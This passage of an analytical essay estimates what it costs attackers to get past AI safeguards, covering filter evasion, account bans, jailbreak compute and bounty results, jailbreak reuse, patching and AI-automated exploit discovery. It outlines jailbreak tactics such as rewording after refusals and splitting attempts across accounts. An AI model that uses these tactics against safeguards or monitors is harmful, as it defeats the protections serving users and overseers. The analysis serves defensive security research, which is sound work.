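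Suppose a filter has 1,000 features and C⁻ is 1,000 times C⁺. Getting within 10% of the smallest change requires an L of 7, so the basic method needs at most 14,000 queries. Getting within 1% requires an L of 10 and at most 20,000 queries. At 5 cents a query, the spammer would pay at most $700 for the first search and $1,000 for the second.

Lowd and Meek also tested their approach on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages. Over half of the successful searches found a message that needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible, and none needed over 50% more. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer could try. The medians exclude runs where the search never got started, which were 16% of runs against one type of filter and 28% against the other. The filters also wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate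 mail, far more than most people would accept.

These theorems don't transfer directly to language models, whose safeguards are rarely linear or convex and whose answers vary. Even simpler filters can be hard to evade. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that accepts only two messages. A spammer who knows one can find the other only by luck or an exponentially long search. Nelson and colleagues show that the number of queries can also grow exponentially when the size of a change is measured by straight-line distance.

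The finding that a refusal can help the attacker probably does carry over. Her chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next, so the cost of success can be well below m/p calculated from her first attempts. But she still needs many queries, and even a small charge for each one adds up. At $1 a query, the median searches in the spam experiment would have cost between $9,000 and $261,000.

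### Charging for failure

A service can do this by making failures expensive. Suppose it closes the attacker's account after a failed attempt with probability b, and she pays the identity price, s, for a new one. She fails (1 − p)/p times on average before she succeeds, so her expected cost is

m/p + bs(1 − p)/p.

In the earlier example, p is 1% and m is 5 cents. If half of all failures lead to a ban and a new account costs $20, she pays $5 for her attempts and $990 for replacement accounts, or about $995 in total. The next table shows how much this total depends on the ban rate and the price of a new account.

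| Chance of a ban per failure | Account costs 10 cents | Account costs $1 | Account costs $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.10 | $5.99 | $24.80 |
| 10% | $5.99 | $14.90 | $203 |
| 50% | $9.95 | $54.50 | $995 |
| 100% | $14.90 | $104 | $1,985 |

The cost of replacement accounts is proportional to the identity price, while the cost of splitting under the quadratic schedule rose only with the square root of that price. Replacement accounts also cost more in total as p falls. If the service reduces her chance of success from 1% to 0.1%, the attack in the example costs about $10,040.

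Bans can make an attacker's costs rise faster than linearly, even without steeply rising charges, if the service recognises dangerous requests more reliably and bans accounts for them more often. Suppose a mild request of size 1 succeeds 10% of the time and 1% of failures lead to a ban, while a request of size 10 succeeds 0.1% of the time and half of failures lead to a ban. If accounts cost $20 each, getting the first request through costs about $2.30 and the second about $10,040, so the cost per unit of size rises from $2.30 to about $1,000.

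X, formerly Twitter, already suspends accounts after about 5 to 10 posts that break its rules on adult images, according to *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025). That is roughly a 10–20% chance of a ban per violation. If accounts cost $1 each, a ban rate that high would raise the cost of the example attack from $5 to between $15 and $25.

Attackers can also reduce the number of failures that count against them. Salmani and colleagues show that when flagged queries to an image classifier cost more, an attacker can lower her total cost by shifting towards queries that are less likely to be flagged. She can also practise on another model, where failures don't affect her account with the target service.

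### Lockouts, spare accounts and many targets

A service can also make a user wait longer after each failure. If the wait starts at one minute and doubles every time, 20 failures lock the account for a total of about two years, so nobody could make 299 attempts.

But this lockout is itself an exponential schedule, with failures in place of attack size, and an attacker can split her attempts over several accounts. The waits after the first three failures are one, two and four minutes, so she can make four attempts on one account in seven minutes, or 100 attempts if she uses 25 accounts at the same time. At $20 an account, that costs her $500. If she is willing to wait eight and a half hours, she can make ten attempts on each of ten accounts for $200. The lockout mostly delays a patient attacker, and how much it costs her depends on the price of accounts.

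Lockouts also work badly when the attacker doesn't care which target she hits. Suppose a bank blocks a card after three wrong PINs, and PINs are random four-digit numbers. A thief with one card has at most a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing correctly. A thief who could make two guesses on each of 10,000 cards would have about an 86% chance of getting into at least one account, without getting any card blocked.

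Repeated attempts can also succeed with prompt injection. If a hidden instruction works 0.2% of the time and 1,000 people's agents read it, the chance of at least one success is about 86%, assuming the agents are equally vulnerable and the attempts are independent. Each user's account records at most one suspicious event. To penalize the attacker for failed attempts, the service would have to connect these events and trace them to whoever planted the text.

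### Honest users fail too

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to people with no bad intentions. If a filter wrongly flags a fraction f of honest requests and a flag leads to a ban with probability b, someone who sends n requests gets banned with probability

1 − (1 − fb)ⁿ.

Suppose the filter wrongly flags one honest request in 1,000 and the service bans the user after half of all flags. An honest customer who sends 1,000 requests a year has a 39% chance of being banned that year, so a service with a million such customers would ban about 393,000 of them. The ban rate that raised the attacker's cost to $995 would be intolerable with this filter.

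The service could wait for five flags before it bans anyone. If wrong flags occur at random, only about 0.4% of these customers would reach five in a year, or fewer than 4,000 out of a million. The attacker could then make five failed attempts with each account, and her expected cost would fall from $995 to about $390. That seems a good trade, since the attacker would still face about 40% of the extra cost, and the service would ban about a hundredth as many honest people. With so few bans, staff could also review appeals.

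Wrong flags fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, though. A toxicologist may ask about poisons every working day. If the filter flags 5% of her requests, she can expect her fifth flag after about 100 requests, while most other customers never get close to five. Counting flags over a longer period catches her more often, but counting them over a shorter one gives a patient attacker more attempts without penalty.

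Companies already accept some wrong refusals in exchange for safety. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's classifiers will still block some harmless or borderline uses, though they make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. A blocked user can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. If refusals also counted towards a ban, an honest user who kept rephrasing a blocked question would look much like an attacker making repeated attempts.

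## What attacks on language models have been measured to cost

Researchers have measured how much computation, skill and expert time some attacks on language models take. Most of these studies keep the attacker's goal the same and vary the defence, so they don't show whether a larger attack requires more of these resources.

### Does a more harmful request take more computation?

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) report the measurement closest to this claim in *Risk Under Pressure*. They argue that defenders should try to make attacks require enough resources to deter realistic attackers, rather than seek a perfect defence. They therefore measured both how often each attack succeeded and how many arithmetic operations it took.

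The study tested three existing kinds of attack on ten small models that anyone can download. One puts the request into ready-made templates, another uses a second language model to reword it after each refusal, and the third uses the target's own parameters to optimize the wording. Each attack had up to ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. The table shows the average computation used per request, in trillions of operations, by the time half of the requests had succeeded. A dash means the attack never succeeded on half of them.

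| Model | Templates | Rewording | Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3 after its first stage of fine-tuning | 52.4 | – | – |
| Tulu 3 after its last stage | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 31.3 | – |
| The same Qwen3 with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

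Template attacks took the least computation in every row, and an attacker is free to choose them. The larger Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much computation to attack by optimization as the smaller one, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. Extra safety training increased the computation needed for template attacks by 16%, but it also made the optimization attack succeed where it had previously failed. Further training of Tulu 3 halved the computation needed to attack it with templates.

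These attacks all cost very little money. Running the templates or the rewording attack on all 200 requests took up to about an hour on one graphics processor, and optimization took three to ten hours. If the processor rents for $1 an hour, the attacker pays at most about half a cent per request for the cheaper attacks and 5 cents for optimization. She could avoid some of this computation by reading the answers herself to judge whether they were harmful. In the paper, another model did this after each attempt, which by the paper's formula took several times as much computation as getting the answer from a 4-billion-parameter model.

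Ehghaghi and colleagues then compared six categories of harm, using templates on the Qwen3 model with extra safety training. Attacks in the harassment and bullying category took the most computation, about five times as much as those in cybercrime, which took the least. Requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs fell between the two. On a second set of 100 requests, expert advice took the most computation, about three times as much as privacy violations, which took the least.

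The order therefore does not fit the claim, unless bullying is the most harmful category on the list. The range of costs is also too small. Even if the categories were in the right order, a fivefold rise in cost would be less than linear if the most harmful category were more than five times as harmful as the least.

The likely explanation is that developers train models more thoroughly on some kinds of harm than on others. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some categories get over three times as much coverage in safety-training data as others. If so, a developer could presumably raise the cost of the worst requests by training on more of them, but the cost doesn't automatically rise with the harm.

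These results come from small models without the safeguards that companies add to their products. The attacks didn't adapt to the defence, and an automated judge, which can be wrong, decided what counted as success. Ehghaghi and colleagues also counted every success equally, though they suggest weighting successes by severity in future work.

Other tests also give little sign that resistance rises with harm. In *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation published by the research organisation FAR.AI, low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98–100% of the time in every domain tested, from cyberattacks to nuclear weapons. The model had refused all the harmful requests when asked directly. But success rates this close to 100% would show little difference between domains even if the attackers' effort had varied.

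*The Missing Red Line* (2026) examined how models behave under commercial pressure, for example to play down a health risk. Models were no more reluctant when the possible consequences were critical than when they were minor. This suggests that a model's own resistance may not rise with the stakes, though it isn't a measurement of attack costs. One model, Claude Opus 4.5, had no catastrophic failures in any scenario, so the problem may be fixable.

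*Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether jailbreaks work more easily on risks that models treat as less harmful. The models were more vulnerable to requests for hazardous information than to other kinds of request. If models resist more when they judge a request to be more harmful, an attacker can try to lower the cost of an attack by influencing that judgement.

### What a defender gets for more computation

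*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) examines how much more compute an attacker needs when the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. In adversarial training, the defender attacks their own model and then trains it on the attacked examples. Most of the experiments used classifiers, such as spam filters, built from language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters.

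For each size of model, they worked out how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. Suppose the attacker's computation, A, depends on the defender's, D, as

A = kDᵇ,

where k is a constant. If b is 2, a defender who spends ten times as much forces the attacker to spend 100 times as much. This would be the kind of convex return that Budish attributes to cryptography. If b is 0.5, the attacker has to spend only about three times as much.

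On the spam task, b was below 1 for every model size, so a defender who doubled the training budget forced the attacker to spend more, but less than twice as much. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a 2024 talk about the project's earlier results, Gleave had said that the attacker's and defender's spending grew in proportion, and that the defender had to spend orders of magnitude more than the attacker.

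Defenders are better off than this comparison suggests, because they pay for training once, while the attacker's cost in these experiments was for a single message. A spammer sending a million messages would pay that cost a million times, unless one attack worked on many messages.

Increasing model size also helped the defender. Howe and colleagues measured each side's computation as a share of what it took to train the original model, and found that for the same share spent on defence, attacking a larger model took a larger share. If the trend continues, attacking could eventually take more computation than defending. Gleave responded to this kind of hope by arguing that larger models are also more valuable to exploit.

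An attacker may be able to avoid the extra effort by changing the attack slightly. Howe and colleagues trained the models on attacks that add text at the end of a message. When they put the text at the beginning instead, the training did not reliably protect models of any size. Larger models resisted attacks better than small ones when the added text came near the end, so their training did transfer to some new attacks.

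Attackers' success rate rose smoothly and predictably with more computation. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that with some attacks, the success rate can grow exponentially with the number of attempts. In the spam experiments, the attacker always wanted one wrong label on one message. More computation raised the chance of getting that label but didn't make the attack larger, so these experiments can't show whether larger attacks require more computation.

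A defender can also use more computation each time the model answers. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues varied how long two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering. They also varied the attacker's resources, such as the number of attempts or prompt length. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while the attacker, who controlled some of the text it read, tried to make it answer 42.

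In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The researchers had not trained the models against the attacks, so the defender didn't need to know in advance what the attack would look like. In that respect, the result is more encouraging than Howe and colleagues'.

Requests for harmful help were an exception. Attackers sometimes found wordings that a model could answer without clearly breaking the rules, and more reasoning didn't reduce their success in these cases. Human graders often disagreed about them. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but may not help much when the rule is vague.

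The defender also uses the extra reasoning on honest requests, although honest users get better answers as a result. The attacker's goal stayed the same, as in Howe and colleagues' study, so the results are about how much compute the defender uses, not the size of the attack.

### Skill as a barrier

More computation may not help an attacker who lacks skill. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as attackers so that they could vary skill precisely. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, after removing the attacking models' safety training so that they would not refuse. Each attacking model had up to 25 attempts to get its target to comply with each of the same 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured each model's skill by its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning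 in many subjects.

For a given target, the success rate p depended on the gap between the two models' capabilities. Panfilov and colleagues fitted the relation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × gap,

where the gap is positive if the attacker is more capable, and α and β are constants for that target. This gives an S-shaped curve. For example, if α is 0 and β is 2, an attacker succeeds 12% of the time at a gap of −1, 50% at a gap of 0 and 88% at a gap of 1.

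This kind of skill works more like a minimum requirement than a fee. An attacker far below the target's level will usually fail however much she values success, so the safeguard blocks her rather than deterring her, while one well above that level gets through easily. A rich attacker who lacks the skill may be able to hire someone who has it or use a more capable model.

Getting past a safeguard may also take different skills from doing harm. Attackers' success rates correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with those in science and engineering. A persuasive person who knows little biology might therefore get past the safeguard more often than a biologist, but would find the answers harder to use.

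Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their capability predicted, apparently because their developer had put more into safety training. Panfilov and colleagues excluded these models when calculating that a target's capability explained 83% of the variation in its vulnerability.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models' capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks that people had developed in a public competition. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them.

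Panfilov and colleagues gave all their targets the same safety instructions and attacked them with language models, whose skill has a clear limit, whereas AISI compared models as they were against some of the best attacks that people could find. The results for the four Llama models suggest that AISI is right about the importance of effort. They also make it risky to forecast from capability alone, as Panfilov and colleagues do when they predict that human attackers will become less effective as models improve.

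### Hours of expert work

AISI also measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. By the time its report came out in December 2025, AISI had found one in every system it had tested (AI Security Institute, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025).

The time experts need to get past safeguards has risen for some systems. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, with experts seeking help with biological misuse from both. They needed 10 minutes with the earlier system, because a publicly known weakness still worked, and over 7 hours with the later one, which required a new jailbreak. If an expert charges $200 an hour, the cost rose from about $33 to more than $1,400. Because the harm was the same in both tests, this increase of about 40 times measures the effect of better safeguards.

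AISI's comparison of different harms within one model is more relevant to the claim. Experts needed much more time to break the model for biological misuse than for other kinds. Since a biological weapon could do far more damage than most other misuse, the time required does seem to rise with severity, unlike in Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests.

The difference is probably because companies have built extra safeguards specifically for biology, such as separate models that monitor conversations. AISI also suggests that harmful requests are easier to block in areas with fewer legitimate uses. So a developer can make some of the worst requests take the most effort to jailbreak, but has to build the defence for each category. Even within a category, AISI found that models sometimes answered malicious requests without any jailbreak.

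To show a superlinear cost from two categories, we need some estimate of how much worse one is than the other. If biological misuse takes 40 times as long to unlock as the other category but does 1,000 times as much harm, the attacker spends 96% less time per unit of harm.

### Bounties and thousands of hours

Anthropic has published more detailed figures from red teaming, in which people act as attackers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a safeguard in which one extra model checked users' requests and another checked the main model's answers. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

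Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but it depended on a software error that let participants see some text after the safeguard had flagged it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that indirect routes like this make the effort an attack requires hard to calculate.

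If every hour of work had the same chance of finding a universal jailbreak, no successes in 4,720 hours would imply, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least about 1,600 hours on average. At $100 an hour, that would cost at least about $160,000.

But people's hours aren't equally productive, and a few experts may achieve more than hundreds of other people. In February 2025, Anthropic held a public demonstration in which anyone could try to get through eight levels. According to AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025), four participants had passed all eight after five days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The $160,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would pay.

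The bounty doesn't establish a minimum price for a universal jailbreak either. Nobody produced one for a chance at $15,000, but an attacker who valued success at $1 million might have paid for much more work. Participants also had to disclose what they found to receive the money, which an attacker who planned to use the jailbreak wouldn't want to do.

The tested version refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic and about 24% to the computation required.

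*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several later designs. The first row of the table below is a version of the 2025 design, which checks requests and answers separately. The "exchange" design judges each answer together with its request. The two-stage design uses a model that needs little compute to choose which conversations a more accurate one examines. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

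| Safeguard | Attackers' queries | Serious weaknesses found | Queries per weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| Exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |

At 5 cents a query, finding a serious weakness would cost about $2,700 in the first row and $5,700 in the other two, plus the attackers' time. The improvement is less certain than it looks because so few weaknesses were found. Even if the exchange design were no better than separate checks, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about a quarter of the time.

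The hours spent finding attacks are harder to compare. Against separate checks, participants found four attacks that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the usual detail, taking an average of 27 hours for each. They found only one such attack against the exchange design, and it took 100 hours. At $100 an hour, those times cost $2,700 and $10,000, but a single discovery is weak evidence of how long the next would take. For the two-stage design, the paper gives an average of 33 hours per serious weakness, but most of those weaknesses may not get the model to answer every question.

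No participant got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail. However, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. This again suggests that bounty results can overestimate the effort the most capable attackers need.

The final system combines the two-stage design with a check on the main model's internal activity. People spent over 1,700 hours attacking it without finding a way to make it answer all eight questions in nearly full detail. It had the best results of all the systems tested, but because people spent fewer hours on it, the calculation used for the 2025 test would only put the average time per discovery at 570 hours or more. Nearly full detail is a stricter standard than half the usual detail, so a less complete jailbreak might exist.

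The final system gave more protection than the exchange design with about a fortieth of the computation, and it flagged less ordinary traffic, only 0.05%. Howe and colleagues' slopes describe what happens when a defender scales up the same defense, and a better design can improve on those slopes.

Some attacks also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions while it followed the instructions in two attacks that had worked against the older safeguard. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker who can't tell right answers from wrong ones might gain very little from answers that are wrong more than half the time. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that a persistent attacker could find one that reduces accuracy less.

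These tests varied the design of the safeguard and, to some extent, the model behind it, the questions and the payments. They all concerned the same broad class of weapons, so they can't show whether a more harmful request costs more. Finding a universal jailbreak is also mostly a one-time cost.

### The missing cost curve

No study discussed here measures how the cost of an attack rises with its severity when attackers adapt to the defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared several kinds of harm, but with fixed attacks. Anthropic's participants could adapt, but they all had the same kind of target. AISI's study comes closest, because its experts adapted and tried different categories, but the published comparison doesn't put those categories on a scale of harm.

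Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than fixed ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), who designed attacks against 12 specific defences and got past them more than 90% of the time. The original tests of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero. A cost measured with fixed attacks is therefore best read as an upper limit on the cost to a capable attacker.

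Researchers would also need a scale of harm that doesn't depend on the cost of the attack. Anthropic published a draft scale in 2026 for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from 0 to 4, and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score adds up how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily she can turn it into a working attack, and how easily she can find it.

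The scale is useful for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but it would be misleading as a measure of attack size because its last two items give higher scores to jailbreaks that take less effort. If researchers plotted effort against the total score, effort might seem to fall as severity rose even if it didn't. The first two items alone would be a better starting point.

With such a scale, researchers could give experienced attackers a fixed budget and assign them tasks at three or more levels of harm, using harmless stand-ins for the most dangerous ones. Letting participants keep whatever they didn't spend would give them a reason to look for the cheapest route. The researchers would need to record the cost of every failed attempt and ask participants who gave up whether they had run out of ideas or decided the reward wasn't worth more work.

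## One discovery, many uses, and the falling price of attack labour

A universal jailbreak can take an expert many hours to find, but once someone has it, each further use may cost only a few cents. If the discovery costs F, each use costs m, and people use it N times, the average cost per use is

F/N + m.

Suppose F is $50,000 and m is 5 cents.

| Number of uses | Share of the discovery cost | Average cost per use |
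|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000.05 |
| 100 | $500 | $500.05 |
| 10,000 | $5 | $5.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 cents | 10 cents |

An attacker who spends $50,000 to discover an attack and gains $20 from each use breaks even after about 2,500 uses. A hundred people who would never spend $50,000 on their own could also split the cost and pay $500 each.

A steep schedule therefore deters reuse only if the defender charges for every use. If a dangerous request costs $100 each time, the 10,000th use costs as much as the first. A charge on the search for a jailbreak, such as a penalty for failed attempts, becomes part of F, which attackers spread over all later uses. Even when the defender charges for every use, an attacker whose jailbreak also lowers the risk score pays the low price each time.

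### What limits the number of uses

A jailbreak stops being useful when the defender notices it and fixes the weakness. Suppose each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of alerting the defender. On average, attackers get 1,000 uses before the defender notices, plus any more they manage before the patch. The table shows the discovery cost per use, averaged over many jailbreaks that each cost $50,000 to find.

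| Uses per day | Patched after an hour | Patched after a day | Patched after ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50 | $45 | $25 |
| 10,000 | $35 | $4.55 | $0.50 |

If attackers share the jailbreak widely, the defender notices it in about two and a half hours instead of ten days. If the defender then patches it within an hour, sharing cuts the cost per use by less than a third. If the patch takes ten days, sharing makes each use 50 times cheaper, so secrecy matters much less to the attackers.

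Sellers also have reason to limit their customers because any customer might report the jailbreak to the developer. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, a seller with 100 customers has a 63% chance that at least one will. A developer that buys jailbreaks on the black market, as in the safety case described earlier, adds to this risk. But resale can also make the cost per request very low. A relay like the one that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days could recover the price of a $50,000 jailbreak by charging about 17 cents a request.

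A defender could also give different users different safeguards. If a company ran ten versions of its filter, a jailbreak that worked against only one of them would get about a tenth as many uses, and the discovery cost per use would rise tenfold. This wouldn't help against a weakness that all ten versions shared.

Account bans mainly raise m. If accounts cost $20 and the company bans each one after ten uses, the bans add $2 to every use, but the jailbreak still works from the next account.

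### How quickly defenders can patch

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a defender can learn from one example of a jailbreak. A language model used the example to generate up to 1,000 similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then trained an input filter on these attacks and on harmless requests.

They tested this with six types of attack on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. After one observed example of each type, the success rate of further attacks fell by 99.6% for the same types and by 93.6% for modified versions, which stood in for attackers who adjust to the patch. Much of the improvement came from the invented attacks. A filter trained only on the observed examples let through about 12% of attacks, compared with 1.3% for one trained on the full set. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

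A 93.6% reduction in success rate means an attacker with a modified version needs about 15 times as many attempts per success. If she used to succeed 30% of the time at 5 cents an attempt, her cost per success rises from 17 cents to about $2.60. That is still far less than the cost of finding a new jailbreak, so the patch needs to be combined with bans or other penalties for failure.

Peng and colleagues also describe when fast patching is not enough. The company has to notice the first example, and in their tests they assumed that it could recognise harmful answers after sending them. If a single answer can cause great harm, the patch comes too late. N is then 1, and that one use has to be worth the whole discovery cost to the attacker.

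Later designs adapt to attacks continuously. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new wave of attacks, although the slowest case took 38. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) observes that attackers learn from each failed attempt while most defences retain nothing, and proposes a defence that learns from the attacks it meets. The defence in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) detected 3.3% of attacks when it had no stored knowledge and 80% after an average of 90 hostile prompts. If it blocked everything it detected and each attempt were independent, the average number of attempts an attacker needed to succeed would rise from about one to five.

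The time a company takes to notice and fix a jailbreak in a live service limits N, but all of these results count examples or updates, not hours or days. AISI's 10-minute jailbreak used a weakness that was already public, so companies can be slow.

A company that runs a model on its own machines can at least patch it for everyone at once. Software on other people's computers stays vulnerable until each owner installs the update, and a developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model.

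### When software does the searching

At $200 an hour, $50,000 pays for 250 hours of expert work. If a language model can do most of the search, F depends more on the price of running the model than on an expert's wages.

That price has fallen quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. For other tests and levels of performance, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The data run from April 2023 to March 2025, and the fastest falls came near the end, so they may not have continued.

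If the price fell 40-fold per year, a search that costs $1,000 now would cost $25 in a year. If an attacker could use this kind of labour to meet the costs set by a steep schedule, the same budget would buy a larger attack each year. The attack would be about 6.3 times as large as the year before under the quadratic schedule, or about 5.3 units larger under the exponential one.

The price per token (a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes) can exaggerate the saving if newer models write more to reach an answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold per year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold per year on problems from a 2024 competition. An attacker who needs the newest model's abilities also has to wait for cheaper models to match them.

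Redwood Research compared what AI models and people cost for the same tasks, using data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Among the tasks that models completed, longer ones did not cost more relative to human labour. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete kept doubling about every three months. These results suggest that a long search won't deter attackers just because it would take a person a long time, though they are not measurements of attacks.

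### What AI-found vulnerabilities cost

The most direct figures on attack labour come from software security. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes searches that needed almost no human help after the first instruction.

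One search ran the model 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of under $20,000. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so a better estimate of F for that flaw alone is close to $20,000. The search also found several dozen other problems. If it found 40 in all, each cost about $500. A search of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

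Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. In another test, the model started from flaws that developers had already fixed and wrote programs to exploit them. One of the more difficult exploits took under a day to write and cost less than $2,000. According to Anthropic, this kind of work had taken skilled researchers days to weeks per flaw. At $200 an hour, two 40-hour weeks of a researcher's time would cost $16,000.

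The attacker can then reuse the exploit on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix. Spread over 1,000 machines, a $2,000 exploit adds $2 to the cost of each attack. Owners may not have long to update. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* notes that the developers of FreeBSD, another operating system, patched a serious flaw on March 26, 2026, and a security firm had publicly exploited it by March 29. The firm used an older Claude model, though Carlini and colleagues say that model needed human guidance.

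Better models also cut costs by failing less often. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a set of Firefox flaws. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with the newer Mythos Preview, the model produced 181. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview also wrote an exploit that almost always worked for a flaw whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Reliability matters because an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit.

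Most of these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own product, and the prices cover running the model, not paying the people who set up the tests and checked the results. Bruce Schneier and David Lie point out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, that Anthropic didn't publish the model's overall false-alarm rate. If an attacker had to pay an expert to check hundreds of false reports, the search could cost much more than the computing bill. False reports are less of a problem for the memory errors that Anthropic mostly looked for, because an automatic tool can confirm which ones are real.

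### Friction and hard barriers

These tests bear directly on steep costs, because a model can work quickly and in bulk through steps that make an attack tedious but not impossible. Carlini and colleagues therefore expect defences that rely mainly on "friction rather than hard barriers" to become considerably weaker against attackers who use such models. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, goes further, saying that defences based on the idea that "no attacker would bother" no longer hold.

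The line between the two isn't always clear. One of the hard barriers that Carlini and colleagues recommend places the core of the operating system at a random location in memory, so that an attacker doesn't know where to find it. Mythos Preview got round this several times on Linux by using a second vulnerability to learn the location. The barrier still helped, because the attacker needed another flaw and not just more patience. After several thousand scans, the model also failed to exploit any of the remotely reachable Linux flaws, because of the system's layers of defence.

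Other barriers were less effective. Cheng and colleagues report a test on 41 flaws in V8, the component of Chrome that runs websites' code. In over half of the cases, Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox meant to contain such flaws.

Much of what a steep schedule imposes on attackers is friction in this sense. Software can reword a request after each refusal, divide a question into parts or keep track of hundreds of accounts, so a schedule that relies on these tasks taking up a person's time gets weaker as models improve. Automating the tasks doesn't reduce a $100 fee, although the software may find a way to avoid paying it. A check that requires a real passport is closer to a hard barrier, as long as the attacker can't fake one.

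### Defenders can automate too

Cheap labour also helps defenders find and fix weaknesses. In *AI Safety Paradox*, the AI researcher Richard Socher argues that it should eventually favour the defender. Suppose a system has a finite number of weaknesses and each costs c to find and fix. A defender with budget B can fix B/c of them. As c falls towards zero, the defender can afford to fix them all, leaving none for the attacker to find.

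Suppose a system has 10,000 weaknesses, the defender has $10 million and the attacker has $100,000. Both search at random and pay the same amount per weakness found, and the defender goes first.

| Cost per weakness | Defender fixes | Attacker looks at | Chance that at least one is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 10 | Almost 100% |
| $2,000 | 50% | 50 | Almost 100% |
| $1,010 | 99% | 99 | 63% |
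| $1,000 | 100% | 100 | 0% |

Socher's conclusion holds in the last row, but the attacker remains almost certain to succeed until the defender has fixed nearly everything. Falling costs therefore help the defender very little until that point, and then a great deal. Carlini and colleagues similarly expect a difficult transition before defenders gain the advantage. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random inputs to make it crash. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and at first they did, but fuzzers are now a standard tool for securing software.

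Socher names two conditions under which the argument fails. The first is that attackers' costs fall much faster than defenders'. This may already be happening, because after finding a flaw, defenders must also confirm it, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and get users to install it. When Anthropic published its post in April 2026, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues that defenders can't keep pace, because attackers have stronger incentives to automate and fewer obstacles.

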